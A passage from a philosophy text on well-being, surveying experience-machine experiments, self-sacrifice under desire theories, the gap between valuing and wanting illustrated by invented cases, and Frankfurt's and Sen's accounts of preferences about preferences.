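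Researchers have since tested step 3. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 scenario to first-year philosophy and marketing students, and 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven (2018) used a shorter version in *Nozick's experience machine* and found that 71% preferred reality. But about a third of the students who refused the machine in Weijers's study gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as a worry that the machine might fail. Weijers also discounted answers from people who found the machine scary or unnatural, which is less fair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for refusing.

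Felipe De Brigard suspected that people were attached to the life they already had, whether or not it was real. Psychologists call this kind of irrational attachment status quo bias. De Brigard reversed Nozick's example. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retold his version, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. If reality mattered as much as Nozick's readers seemed to think, most people should say yes.

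When De Brigard told participants that their real lives would be worse, only 3 of 24 chose reality. That is far below Weijers's 84%, but the samples were different, and a worse life is a good reason to stay in the machine. A more useful version stressed only that reality would be unlike the life they knew, without making it better or worse, and 59% chose to stay. Basil Smith ran a similar test with a more varied group of people in two countries, and 71% stayed.

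Smith thought this showed less bias than it seemed to. Leaving the machine also meant leaving everyone you knew, and his own experiments suggested that this loss could account for much of the effect. Wanting to keep one's friends is hardly irrational. But these friends were part of the program, so people who stayed for them were valuing something else above contact with reality.

Weijers tried to remove the attachment by asking about a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has been switching between the machine and reality without noticing. He has spent half his life in each, and his time in the machine was far more enjoyable. In an early run of the experiment, 75 of 124 students (60%) thought Boris should connect permanently. When the scenario did not divide his past this way, 45 of 93 (48%) thought so. The difference was borderline statistically significant.

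Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias best explains why people refuse Nozick's offer, and De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds aversion to risk. The results weaken the argument at step 4, since much of the original 84% seems to have come from something other than a preference for reality. But they don't support hedonism either. Boris would enjoy himself much more in the machine, so if hedonism were obviously right, nearly everyone should have told him to connect, and 40% did not. Weijers concludes that the improved scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories on which only states of mind count.

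Eden Lin proposes a version in which nobody chooses anything. Two people have lives that feel exactly alike throughout, but one of them is in a machine. If the person outside has the better life, experience can't be all that matters, and attachment to the status quo can't explain the judgement. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, object that contact with reality is now a "freebie". People may favour the option with a free extra when two options are otherwise the same, without thinking that the extra is worth anything in itself. This worry is reasonable, though it would apply to almost any test of a single good that holds everything else fixed.

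Heathwood discusses a similar pair of lives. Kidnappers put a sleeping woman, Nora, into a machine that gives her exactly the experiences she would have had anyway. Heathwood can't deny that something is amiss with her life, but he finds it odd to say that being put in the machine harmed her. She has lost real achievement and real friendship, and people care about both. They may care about them for reasons beyond their own well-being, because a person can think a real life is better than a simulated one without thinking it is better for them. If so, step 5 fails even if everyone refuses the machine for the reason Nozick gave.

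### Lives that are better, but not better for the person

Korva, the student who considers giving up meat, seems to face a choice between a life that is better for her, in which she eats meat, and a morally better life, in which she doesn't. Heathwood adds that a life can be good by being meaningful or by showing excellence, for instance at chess or the jazz trombone. Korva's vegetarian life may also be more meaningful, since she would be giving up some of her own well-being to support a good cause. Each of these kinds of goodness, including her own well-being, gives her some reason to choose a life.

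Most theories of well-being support Heathwood's view that Korva herself is better off eating meat. She would have more pleasure, and by giving up meat she would lose some friendship and health, which most lists of goods include. The desire theory probably gives the same result, though her wish to do right counts for something. The value fulfilment theory is the exception, because at the moment of choice she thinks that eating meat is indefensible, so the vegetarian life may fulfil her values better. But if she keeps eating meat, she will later be amazed that she ever thought of stopping, and she will be living up to the values she has by then.

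To ask which of Korva's lives is better overall, we need the wider idea of a good life. As a first approximation, *The Concept of a Good Life* (Haybron, 2020) defines such a life as one that is desirable on the whole, given every value that counts in assessing a person's life. Well-being is one of these values, and there may be several others.

Haybron introduces the idea through Andreas, a guitar-maker of 74 who has just received a terminal diagnosis and wonders whether he should be glad of how his life went. He was irritable and anxious for most of it. He could have built very good guitars for a larger firm nearby, which would have been fulfilling and much less stressful. Instead he worked alone and tried to make each instrument as close to perfect as he could. He thinks he would have been better off at the firm, but he is glad of the path he took.

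A friend lends Andreas a philosophy textbook, but it doesn't help much. Jeremy Bentham would judge how well Andreas fared by how much pleasure he had, and whether he acted rightly by how much pleasure he gave everyone. He doesn't show Andreas how to combine the two judgements. He also values beauty and fine workmanship only as sources of pleasure, though Andreas would have named them first if asked what mattered in life.

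Andreas does not claim that his life was better overall than the easier one. He suspects that the two are roughly on a par, and that he could reasonably have chosen either. His example therefore supports the modest conclusion that a life can be worse for the person who lives it without being a worse life overall. This is enough to show that the two rankings differ. Ruth may be a clearer case of a life that is better overall, because other people's lives are at stake. If her programme would save many children, it is hard to believe that her Thursday swims and evenings with her sister make the two lives equal.

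Some people will doubt that we can make such overall assessments. Haybron replies that we at least make comparisons. Andreas would have had less reason to be pleased with his life if he had been miserable throughout or had left the world a worse place. We want our children to avoid both, and not just because we think harming others would make them unhappy.

### Self-sacrifice

If Ruth goes abroad for the villagers' sake, knowing that her own life will go worse, it seems natural to call this a sacrifice. Mark Overvold argued in 1980 that some desire theories make sacrifices impossible. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college. The man's only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so after careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident. The sons go to college and have happy lives. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*,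 Heathwood (2011) adds that if the father had lived, he would have felt guilty from time to time, but would have got over it and had a long and satisfying life. The father knows all this when he decides.

The father plainly gives up a good life for his sons. But if the best life for a person is the one they most prefer when they have the facts, he has sacrificed nothing. He has the facts and prefers to die, so on this view dying is best for him. If people always do what they most want, the same reasoning applies to every informed and voluntary act. Sen called this "definitional egoism" because it makes everyone self-interested whatever they do.

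Overvold's own solution was to count only desires about oneself. Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If you badly want your team to win and it wins, your evening has gone well in at least that respect, although the match was not about you. Parents would say the same about their children's success.

Heathwood replies that the argument works against only one kind of desire theory, which he calls Life Preferentism. It ranks lives by how much the person now wants to lead each one. Desire Satisfactionism, which he prefers, ranks them by how well each life satisfies the desires the person would have during that life. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the father's early death satisfies his wish for his sons, worth 50 units, and frustrates other desires worth 10. If he lives, he gains a net 10 units a year for thirty years and loses 60 because his sons miss college. His balance is 40 if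 he dies and 240 if he lives. He prefers to die, but living would be far better for him, so his death is a sacrifice.

Heathwood argues that a well-informed person may not prefer the life that would satisfy more of their desires, because they can know that they will want something later and not care enough about it now. Some people do this out of weakness, as when they avoid the dentist, and others do it out of kindness. To illustrate kindness, Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good woman two lives. In one, she enjoys every luxury and wants nothing else, while everyone around her is miserable. In the other, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes. She can see that the luxurious life would satisfy her desires far better, but she can't bring herself to choose it.

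The father gives up a distant future, but sacrifices in the present are harder to explain. Alice badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday night but spends the evening helping at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. Since she stays there freely, being there seems to be what she most wants, so she seems to be getting more satisfaction than she would at the disco. Heathwood points out that this compares the wrong desires. How good the disco would have been for her depends on the desires she would have had there, such as to go on dancing with this partner or to hear the end of this song. She doesn't have those desires at the soup kitchen, even if she knows she would have had them at the disco. If she would have spent the whole night at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, it is much less clear that she has given anything up.

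This defence of the desire theory succeeds, but it makes the theory less attractive to people who liked it for letting each person decide what is good for them. The father's firm and well-informed preference has no special authority over the desires he would have had later in life. Heathwood accepts this and thinks it an advantage, because the overall value of a life then doesn't change with the person's opinion of it, whereas on the life-satisfaction theory it can.

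His later view, that people benefit only from satisfied desires they are aware of, would make the father's sacrifice even larger. The father dies before his eldest son starts college, so he gets nothing from it. Ruth would see the wells working, so the theory implies that part of what she does for the villagers is also good for her. Whether going abroad is a sacrifice then depends on whether this benefit makes up for her lonely evenings.

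### Is the worth of a life part of a person's good?

Aristotle would have denied that Ruth has to choose between her own good and the better life. He thought the good for human beings lies in exercising reason well, which includes acting virtuously, and he nowhere recommended self-sacrifice. On this view, if going abroad is the virtuous choice, it is also the best choice for Ruth. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that his argument appears to confuse being a good example of a human being with having a life that is good for oneself. Andreas similarly objects that, in his experience, the lives we admire and the lives we envy are often different.

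In *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, Badhwar defends the more moderate view that well-being is happiness in a worthwhile life. A worthwhile life requires some understanding of one's own life and of human life in general. It also requires a disposition to think for oneself about important matters, and to seek the truth about them and live by it. On this account, people with bad values are not doing well however much they enjoy their lives, and good values without enjoyment are not enough either. Badhwar can therefore agree with Heathwood that Ira's friendships would not have benefited him.

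Wayne Sumner, the defender of the life-satisfaction theory, thinks that views like this confuse well-being with other kinds of value. He argues that a person of perfect virtue can be wretched, so virtue can't be what makes a life good for someone. Badhwar answers that this shows only that virtue is not enough, and that it may still be necessary. The reply is fair, but Badhwar still needs cases in which someone is happy, lacks a worthwhile life and does badly for that reason. The deceived businessman might be one, although people who are unsure whether he was harmed won't find the example convincing.

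Part of this disagreement may be verbal. The murderers Frederick and Rosemary West acted out their fantasies undetected for years, and Philippa Foot denied that anyone who had helped them go on would have benefited them. Others find it obvious that the helper would have, since the Wests were getting what they wanted. The two sides could agree about how the Wests felt, what they wanted and how vile their lives were, and still use "benefit" differently. In a narrow sense the word covers only such things as pleasure, health and getting what one wants, while in a wide sense it covers anything that makes a life worth having, which is close to Haybron's idea of a good life.

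Haybron doesn't think the dispute is only about words. He holds that Aristotle was talking about well-being in the same sense as modern philosophers, and took it for granted that nothing else could make a life worth choosing. We can test this with Stephen Darwall's suggestion that a person's well-being is what we should want for her sake, insofar as we care about her. A friend who cares about Korva will want her to be healthy and to enjoy her meals. Would the friend also want her to be a decent person, for Korva's own sake and not for the animals'? Many parents would want this for their children. If they are right, the dispute raises a real question about well-being, and Aristotle's answer to it is not confused.

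Badhwar's view changes Korva's case more than Ruth's. In the life with meat, Korva stays comfortable partly because she stops thinking about something she had come to see as wrong. She fails to face the truth about an important matter, so the life is less worthwhile and, for Badhwar, less good for her than it looked. The vegetarian life is more worthwhile but not very happy. She would fall short of full well-being either way, and it is no longer obvious that doing the right thing would leave her worse off.

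Ruth could think for herself and face the truth in either life. Running a local water supply is worthwhile, and so is being a good sister and friend. If both lives are worthwhile by Badhwar's standard and Ruth would be happier at home, staying is probably still better for her, and she would be giving something up by going.

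## Evaluative judgement, and why it differs from feeling good and from wanting

Ruth judges that going abroad is the better life, although she expects to feel better at home and on most evenings wants to stay. Sen argued in *The Standard of Living* that valuing something is a different activity from enjoying, wanting or choosing it. A sceptic might say instead that Ruth's judgement is only another feeling or want. If so, evaluative judgement would not be a separate standard for ranking lives, because it would just be felt happiness or preference.

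### Why valuing is a separate activity

Sen was writing against the habit, common in economics, of treating "utility" as the basis of every evaluation. Economists have used the word for pleasure, for the fulfilment of desire and for choice. Whichever they mean, they can treat utility as the thing that has value or as a way of working out the value of other things. That makes six proposals, and Sen thinks none of them is enough to define well-being or the standard of living. His argument about valuing has six steps:

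1. Valuing something is a reflective activity, in which a person considers how much it matters.
2. Being happy is not a way of valuing anything. People can say that they still value something they never got, and that they have learnt to be happy without it.
3. Desiring something often follows from valuing it, but the two are not identical. People can say without contradiction that they desire something they don't value, or desire it more strongly than they value it.
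4. Desire is not, in general, what makes people value things. "I desire it because I value it" is an explanation, but "I value it because I desire it" gets the order wrong.
5. Choice is connected with valuing partly through desire, so it has the same limits. People also choose for many different motives.
6. So people's happiness, desires and choices are at best evidence of what they value.

Step 2 is easy to accept. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may become a truly contented piano tuner and still think, as she did before, that playing was worth more.

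The evidence for step 3 is that certain sentences make sense. This shows that "desire" and "value" have different meanings, but not that anyone actually desires what they don't value. Similarly, we can deny without contradiction that lightning is an electrical discharge, even though it is one. Step 3 needs support from real cases of people desiring things they don't value.

Step 4 has exceptions, as Sen says. Desire is part of the point of satisfying one's curiosity or making love. Eating is similar, since a person who had never been hungry would find it hard to see why others value it so much. Most of us would be sorry to live on tasteless capsules and never feel hungry again, because we value having the appetite as well as satisfying it. But valuing hunger is different from being hungry, so these exceptions don't make valuing a kind of desire.

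Sen's example of two baskets of goods in two years, described earlier as a false conflict, shows why it matters whether utility is the thing valued or a way of valuing other things. The table gives the example with new, made-up figures for enjoyment.

| | Smaller basket | Larger basket |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 (the person has this one) | 10 |
| Second year | 3 | 5 (the person has this one) |

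The second year is better if we use enjoyment to rank baskets, but the first is better, by 8 units to 5, if enjoyment is itself what has value. The same basket brings five fewer units of enjoyment in the second year, and the larger basket makes up only two of them. If enjoyment from the same basket had fallen by less than two units, the second year would have been better by both methods.

So we can't infer how people rank things from how much they enjoyed what they had, even if enjoyment is all they care about. But the example doesn't separate judging from wanting, because the person could both want the larger basket and judge it to be better. To separate them, we need someone who wants one thing but judges another to be better.

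### What moves people and what they value

In *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum mentions a student who watches a full season of a favourite series instead of studying for an exam, even though she believes watching is the worse option. We can call her Mina and suppose the exam is on Monday morning.

Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, a collection that includes his essay "Free Agency", gives a way of describing such cases. A person's valuational system is the set of considerations that, together with their factual beliefs, leads them to judge what to do all things considered. Their motivational system is the set of considerations that moves them to act. The two must overlap a good deal. If someone were never in the least inclined to act on a supposed value, we would doubt that they held it. But the overlap needn't be complete, and Mina's weekend shows how the two can separate:

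1. On Sunday afternoon she thinks about the evening. The series is worth watching, but passing the exam matters more, and she can watch the series on Tuesday. She concludes that she should study.
2. At eight she sits down with her notes. The last episode ended with a character in danger, and she wants to know what happens far more than she wants to revise.
3. She starts the next episode. Nobody is making her do it, and she knows what she is doing. If a friend rang, she would admit that she ought to be studying.
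4. At one in the morning she finishes the sixth episode. She has done what she had the strongest desire to do, and neglected what she valued more.

According to Watson, "what one most wants" can mean either what one desires most strongly or what one values most. This is why Mina could truthfully say both that she did what she wanted all evening and that it wasn't what she really wanted.

Mina does value the series, but less than her desire for it would suggest. Watson also describes people who desire things they don't value at all. A squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. A woman has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath. If we listed what each person values and scored each item, Mina's list might have the exam at 10 and the series at 4. The woman's list wouldn't include drowning her child, even at a low score outweighed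 by her love for the child.

Such desires can last. Watson imagines a man who believes that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, and compares him with someone who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life. The celibate thinks he is giving up something good for something better, while the other man doesn't think he is giving up anything good. Watson admits that cases like this may be rare, because even this man might have to allow that sex would be pleasant. An unsatisfied desire can also be a torment, but that is only a reason to get rid of the desire, which a cold shower might do just as well as sex.

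If a pill could remove Ruth's wish to live near her sister, she would think she had lost something, not that the pill had solved her problem. So she must value living near her sister as well as want it. Her case is closer to Mina's than to the squash player's.

Some of Ruth's reluctance may be different. Watson points out that people may feel guilty about moving away from their family only because of how they grew up, even though they no longer believe they have a duty to stay. Feelings like this are easy to mistake for judgements because people express them in words such as "wicked". Ruth could ask herself whether she thinks leaving her sister would be wrong or only feels bad about the idea.

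It is also possible to want something more without enjoying it more. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it, and argues that they depend on partly separate brain systems. In 2003 Susana Peciña, Berridge and colleagues reported an experiment on mice with a mutation that left about 70% more of the chemical dopamine between their brain cells. These mice ate and drank more than ordinary mice, and they went more directly down a runway to a sweet reward, with fewer pauses. To measure liking, the researchers gave the mice sugar solution and counted facial reactions that indicate pleasure, such as licking. The mutant mice showed no more of these reactions than the others, which suggests that they didn't enjoy the sugar more, even though they were keener to get it.

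Mice don't make considered judgements, so the experiment separates wanting from enjoyment but not from judgement. Still, the result makes it easier to believe that an addict can crave a drug they no longer enjoy and have never thought worth taking. Mina may not have enjoyed the sixth episode much either.

### Four explanations of the same evening

Suppose we know only that Mina watched the series on Sunday night and judges, on reflection, that studying would have been better. At least four different things could have happened.

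| Explanation | What Mina thinks at eight o'clock | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Studying is better | She acted against her judgement |
| Temporary change of judgement | Watching is better tonight | Her desire altered her judgement for a few hours |
| Ignorance | Watching is better, because the exam is on Wednesday | She had the date wrong |
| Mistaken judgement | Studying is better | Her considered judgement was wrong, and her desire was the better guide |

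Philosophers often call the case in the first row akrasia, which means intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Some also call it "weakness of will", but Tenenbaum notes that Richard Holton reserves that term for giving up a resolution too easily.

Holton also thinks that temptation often works by changing what people judge to be best, which he calls judgement shift. At eight o'clock Mina may tell herself that she knows the material and that a relaxed student does better. Watson likewise says that a desire can colour a person's judgement while it lasts, and that they regret it when they are calm again. If this happened to Mina, she both wanted to watch and thought it best, so the two standards agreed at eight o'clock. Her evening judgement conflicted only with the ones she made before and after.

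An evaluative judgement has to be a considered view, so we might not count the one Mina made at eight. But it isn't always obvious which judgement was made calmly. Her judgement on Sunday afternoon could have come from panic about the exam, and the one at eight from a sensible recognition that she had done enough. Watson accepts that this makes it harder to say what a person's values are. Ruth's case is clearer because, although she wants to stay most evenings, she reaches the same conclusion whenever she goes through the reasons. A temporary change of judgement therefore doesn't explain her conflict.

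In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, a review of Hausman's book, Decancq recounts how Hausman illustrates ignorance with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, though she is alive and he could have eloped with her. He chose death, but he didn't want it more than life with Juliet or think it better. Telling him about the sleeping potion would have removed the conflict. We could test for ignorance in Mina's case by telling her the date of the exam. If she then turns off the television, ignorance explains the conflict.

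The last explanation is easy to overlook because we tend to side with the considered judgement. Nomy Arpaly's example is Emily, a student who has always believed that she should get a PhD in chemistry. On the course she becomes restless and sad, for reasons that count against her being there, though she doesn't recognise them as reasons. One day she leaves on impulse. She calls herself lazy and irrational, but feels a relief she can't explain. It seems more accurate to say that Emily's feelings were responding to something her judgement had missed than to call her leaving weakness of will, as an observer might.

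White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, suggests that regret can help us find mistakes about what we care about. People can care about things they don't judge valuable, and fail to care about things they do. If someone expects to regret a choice and then doesn't, the thing they gave up may have mattered less to them than they thought. The opposite happens to Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. He refused to consider a relationship with the housekeeper because he thought it would be improper. Years later she tells him that she has sometimes imagined a life with him, and his heart breaks. He learns from his regret how much he had cared about her.

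Regret is not very steady evidence, as White recognises. Someone who stayed late at work to finish an article may be glad when it wins them a fellowship, and sorry when they notice that they have lost touch with their friends. A lazy student might feel no regret about wasting an evening. Ruth would learn little from feeling relieved for a week after turning down the post, but if she was still relieved after five years, she would have reason to doubt that going would have been the better life for her, though the villagers would still have gone without their wells.

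### Does wanting something mean seeing it as good?

Many philosophers since Plato have held that people desire things only "under the guise of the good", meaning that they see something good in whatever they desire. Others make the same claim about intentional action. If the claim about desire is true, the squash player must see something good in smashing his opponent's face, and wanting looks more like a kind of judging.

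The view is attractive because it explains when we understand what someone is doing. In an example from Tenenbaum, a person pumping water says they are doing it to move the water a mile further south. We naturally ask why. If they say the water will reach children who have no clean water, we don't need to ask again. Warren Quinn described a man who turns on every radio he comes across, although he doesn't want to hear music or anything else. Since he sees nothing good in having the radios on, his behaviour seems more like a tic than something he does for a reason.

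In one version of the view, to desire something is to believe that it is good. Hawkins, in *Desiring the Bad under the Guise of the Good* (2008), argues that this version misdescribes the mother in Watson's example, who wants to drown her crying child. She plainly believes that drowning the child would be bad. If she also believed it would be good, she would be contradicting herself, but she has only been struck by a terrible temptation. Saying that she only believes it would be good to have some quiet changes the example, because what she wants is to drown the child.

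Hawkins and Tenenbaum both prefer to say that what we desire seems good to us, whether or not we believe it is. They compare desires with perceptions. A straight stick looks bent in water, and in the Müller-Lyer illusion two lines look unequal even after we measure them and find them equal. Similarly, smashing the opponent can seem good to the squash player even when he knows there is nothing good about it.

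This version of the view gives Sen and Watson most of what they need. If a desire is an appearance, a person's judgement can contradict it, just as our belief about the lines contradicts how they look. The judgement is then not just another desire, in the same way that measuring the lines is not just another way of looking at them.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a desire is evidence that its object is good. Watson thinks that a desire, as such, is not. But if desires are more like perceptions, Ruth's wish to stay is some evidence that staying is good in some way, as the look of a line is some evidence of its length. She should then hesitate to dismiss a wish that returns almost every evening.

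David Velleman objects that small children want things before they have any idea of "good". Hawkins replies that reaching for a toy need only feel to the child like the thing that makes sense. Tenenbaum compares wanting with believing. A child can want a toy without thinking "this is good", just as she can believe that it's raining without thinking "it is true that it's raining". Both replies seem reasonable.

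Mina is harder for these philosophers to explain than the squash player, because she acts on her desire. If people act only on what they see as good, why doesn't she do what she thinks is better? Donald Davidson answered that a person like Mina makes two judgements. She judges conditionally that, given all the relevant considerations, it is best to study, and unconditionally that it is best to watch the series. The two don't contradict each other, but Mina is irrational, because an unconditional judgement ought to take account of all the considerations. Critics reply that people often act against their unconditional judgements too. Tenenbaum suggests instead that Mina acts on an appearance she has already rejected, just as people sometimes believe things on evidence they know to be bad. On this account she can go on believing all evening that it's best to study, which seems closer to what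 she would tell the friend who rang.

In a 1979 paper, Michael Stocker complained that philosophers overwhelmingly assumed that "the good and only the good attracts". He thought the bad can attract people too. Milton's Satan, for example, seems to want evil because it is evil. Elizabeth Anscombe had argued that even Satan sees something good in it, namely his freedom from having to submit. Velleman called Anscombe's version "a rather sappy Satan".

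Orsi's survey, also called *The Guise of the Good* (2015), describes several other responses to the example of Satan. Joseph Raz thinks that someone who pursues the bad as such is not acting for reasons, though we can still understand what he is doing. Another proposal is that people desire things under the guise of the good in the same sense that birds lay eggs, which is true in general even though some birds never lay any. Satan is then not a counterexample, but a particular desire may involve seeing nothing good in its object. The squash player's desire could therefore be exactly as Watson described it.

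Stocker also denied that the good always attracts. Someone who is exhausted or in despair may still think that her friends are worth seeing, but have no desire to see them. This is awkward for Watson too, because he thought that to judge something good is also to desire it. He could answer that she would want to see her friends if she were well. That may be true, but for now she still judges that it would be good to see them and doesn't want to.

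### Is a preference already a judgement?

Hausman's view that preferences are "total" comparative evaluations seems to leave no room for Ruth's conflict. If her preferences already include everything she thinks relevant, she can't prefer staying and judge that going is better. He bases the view on five assumptions that economists make about preferences:

- People can compare any two options.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
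- Their preference between two options doesn't depend on the context or on what else is available.
- Their preferences stay much the same over the period in question.
- Given what people believe to be available, their preferences determine what they choose.

The last assumption is the important one here. If a person's moral commitments influenced her choices but were not part of her preferences, her preferences would no longer determine what she chose. So her preferences have to include every consideration she takes to be relevant. Nobody's preferences fit all five assumptions exactly, but Hausman thinks they can be close enough in a limited case, such as choosing between a few cars.

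Mina doesn't fit this account easily. Either her total ranking put the series first at eight o'clock, and so differed from her considered judgement, or it put studying first and didn't determine her choice. Hausman can accept either description. He says a total ranking may rest on whim or ignorance, and that the person might abandon it after thinking more carefully. It therefore needn't be an evaluative judgement, which has to be a considered view. He also regards the five assumptions as idealisations. They are useful for explaining and predicting choices, but he thinks this way of understanding preference is poorly suited to studying how people deliberate.

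So Hausman and Sen disagree less about Mina than about the word "preference". As Decancq explains, Sen wanted to keep several concepts of preference to discourage too simple a view of evaluation and choice, while Hausman wants only one. Sen's policy seems better for comparing Ruth's two lives, because a single word would hide the conflict we want to describe.

Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), disagrees with Hausman more deeply. He denies that preferences in economics are judgements that one thing is better than another, and he thinks economists don't need an explicit definition of preference. One of his objections is that forming such judgements would take an enormous amount of weighing, which research in cognitive science suggests people don't do. Hausman replies that he never said they do. He says he calls preferences total only in the sense that whatever influences a choice,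 apart from beliefs and constraints, does so by influencing preferences.

This reply deals with the objection about weighing, but it also makes a preference less like a judgement. Hausman has accepted Francesco Guala's further point that we can attribute preferences to committees, other animals and robots, if we understand preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs. Something can have preferences in this wide sense without having a considered view. If Angner is right, an economist's model of Ruth's preferences may predict whether she takes the post without showing which life she thinks is better.

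### Could we make do with choices?

Some economists go further and identify preference with choice. Decancq attributes one version of this view to Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, in which "utility maximisation" and "choice" are the same thing. The view is appealing because we can observe what people choose but not what they value. Sen thinks it comes partly from an excessive concern with observability, and partly from the odd belief that choice is the only thing about people that we can observe, when we can also listen to what they say.

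Romeo's case shows that the same choice can reflect quite different preferences, depending on what the person believes. Johanna Thoma has defended a version of the choice view that accounts for this by describing people's options as they understand them. On this version, Romeo chose between death and life without Juliet, and his choice does reveal which he preferred. But we can't learn what he believed from his choice alone. Hausman adds that the view can't cover many of the preferences that explain choices. For example, people vote as they do because of who they want to win, though no single voter chooses the winner.

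The economist Decancq wonders how much beliefs matter in everyday economic work, where they are usually held constant. Beliefs may not matter much in a study of which cereal people buy. But Ruth is choosing between two ten-year stretches of her life, and her choice depends heavily on what she believes about each.

The choice view also makes it impossible to say that someone chose what they thought was worse. Defenders might point out that people sometimes choose to protect themselves from their later choices. Suppose that on Sunday afternoon Mina gives the remote control to her brother, and at eight she asks for it back. From these choices alone, we can tell that something is wrong, but not which choice expresses her judgement. She might have panicked in the afternoon and been thinking clearly by eight. To find out, we would have to ask her what she thought and why.

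### Why should judgement have the last word?

Even if judging differs from wanting, it may not deserve more authority. Piper raises this objection to Watson in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. Harry Frankfurt had proposed that the desires a person identifies with are the ones they want to act on. Watson replied that wanting to act on a desire is just another desire, and asked why it should count for more than the others. Piper thinks Watson's own account has the same problem. If values and desires are independent sources of motivation, we still need to know which of them a person identifies with, and why values should take precedence. Watson gives no criteria for deciding whether someone's values are rational, so he has moved the problem from desires to values without solving it.

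Watson's partial answer is that people can reject some of their values only by relying on others, and anyone who rejected all of them would have no point of view left from which to judge anything. A person can disown a craving completely and still have a point of view. This seems right, but it shows only that we can't do without values altogether. Mina could keep all her values and still ask why they should decide what she does on Sunday night.

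A better reason for trusting judgement is that we can check it. If someone shows Ruth that the programme's wells usually fail within two years, she ought to reconsider whether going is better. The same evidence might not change her wish to stay near her sister at all. But checking a judgement helps only to the extent that the person has noticed the reasons that matter. Emily could have given a sensible defence of her PhD, yet her restlessness was still the better guide.

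Piper's objection therefore doesn't remove the difference between judging and wanting, but it does count against giving judgement automatic priority. Ruth can't settle the matter by pointing out that she judges going to be better. If her reasons for going are good, and her wish to stay isn't a sign of something those reasons leave out, she should probably go. She may need to spend some of those evenings finding out what the wish is about.

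## Formal accounts of the gap between wanting and judging better

On evenings when Ruth wants to stay at home, she may also wish she wanted to go. We can represent this by ranking her possible preferences as well as the lives open to her. A bolder idea is that a rational person wants things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. On this view, only irrational people want one thing while judging another to be better. In 1988 the philosopher David Lewis published a proof that this idea conflicts with the standard theory of rational belief.

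### Preferences about preferences

A smoker's desire for a cigarette is a first-order desire, because it is a desire to do something. If she also wants to be rid of that desire, she has a second-order desire, which is a desire about her own desires. Harry Frankfurt made the distinction famous in a 1971 paper, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Some second-order desires come from curiosity. For example, someone might want to crave heroin to find out what craving is like, without wanting to take any.

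Frankfurt was more interested in what he called second-order volitions. A person has one when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stop taking it, and he wants to act on the desire to stop. When he takes the drug anyway, his will isn't free because it isn't the will he wants to have, as notes on Frankfurt from Pomona College explain. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton addict might have the same two desires about the drug, but he wouldn't care which one he acted on.

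In 1974 Richard Jeffrey expressed the same idea in terms of preferences. His smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, but she would prefer to prefer abstaining. If S stands for smoking, N for not smoking and ≻ for "ranks above", her two preferences are:

S ≻ N

(N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N)

These don't contradict each other, because one ranks actions and the other ranks states of mind. It is less obvious that they make sense together, since she wants a preference that would stop her from doing what she prefers, all things considered. The table shows one way they could, using made-up scores for how much she would like each combination of preference and action.

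| | Smokes | Abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers smoking | 6 | 3 |
| Prefers abstaining | 2 | 8 |

While she has a smoker's preferences, smoking is better for her by her own standards, because abstaining would mean a day of craving. The best outcome would be to abstain and not mind. She would gladly take a pill that changed her preference, but without one she will keep smoking. If abstaining without minding had a value of 5 instead of 8, she would have no use for the pill, and Jeffrey's pattern would be much harder to understand.

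Amartya Sen generalised the idea in the 1970s. Three options can be put in six orders, ignoring ties, and a person can rank these orders by how much she would like to have each as her preferences. Sen called the result a meta-ranking. In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", he considered four ways a person might rank the same actions: by what morality recommends, by what she actually chooses, by her own welfare, and by her own interests with any sympathy for others left out. If she ranked these four in that order, her meta-ranking would show something a single list of preferences can't, that her choices are a compromise, less selfish than they could be but not as good as she thinks they should be.

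Suppose Ruth's employers abroad also offer her a two-year post. The table gives three of her six possible orders.

| Order of preference | How Ruth regards it | Place in her meta-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, two years, stay | It matches her considered judgement | 1 |
| Two years, ten years, stay | She could live with it | 2 |
| Stay, two years, ten years | It is what she wants tonight | 3 |

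Ruth may never manage to want ten years abroad more than anything else, but she can see from the middle row which change in her preferences would be next best. She doesn't have to rank the other three orders, since a meta-ranking can be incomplete.

A meta-ranking is still not an evaluative judgement about the options. If the employers withdrew both posts, Ruth might be glad to have the preferences in the bottom row, because they would make her more content at home, and still think that ten years abroad would have been the better life. A person can also judge that a second-order desire is bad to have. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel imagined wanting a Porsche, wanting not to want such things, and concluding that he ought to get rid of the second-order desire because it was spoiling his fun.

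### Watson's objection

Frankfurt hoped that second-order volitions would explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that adding such desires to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". Suppose Ruth wants to act on her wish to go, but out of loyalty to her sister she also wants to act on her wish to stay. If she doesn't care which of these second-order volitions prevails, she is a wanton about her second-order desires. The same question would arise about any third-order desire.

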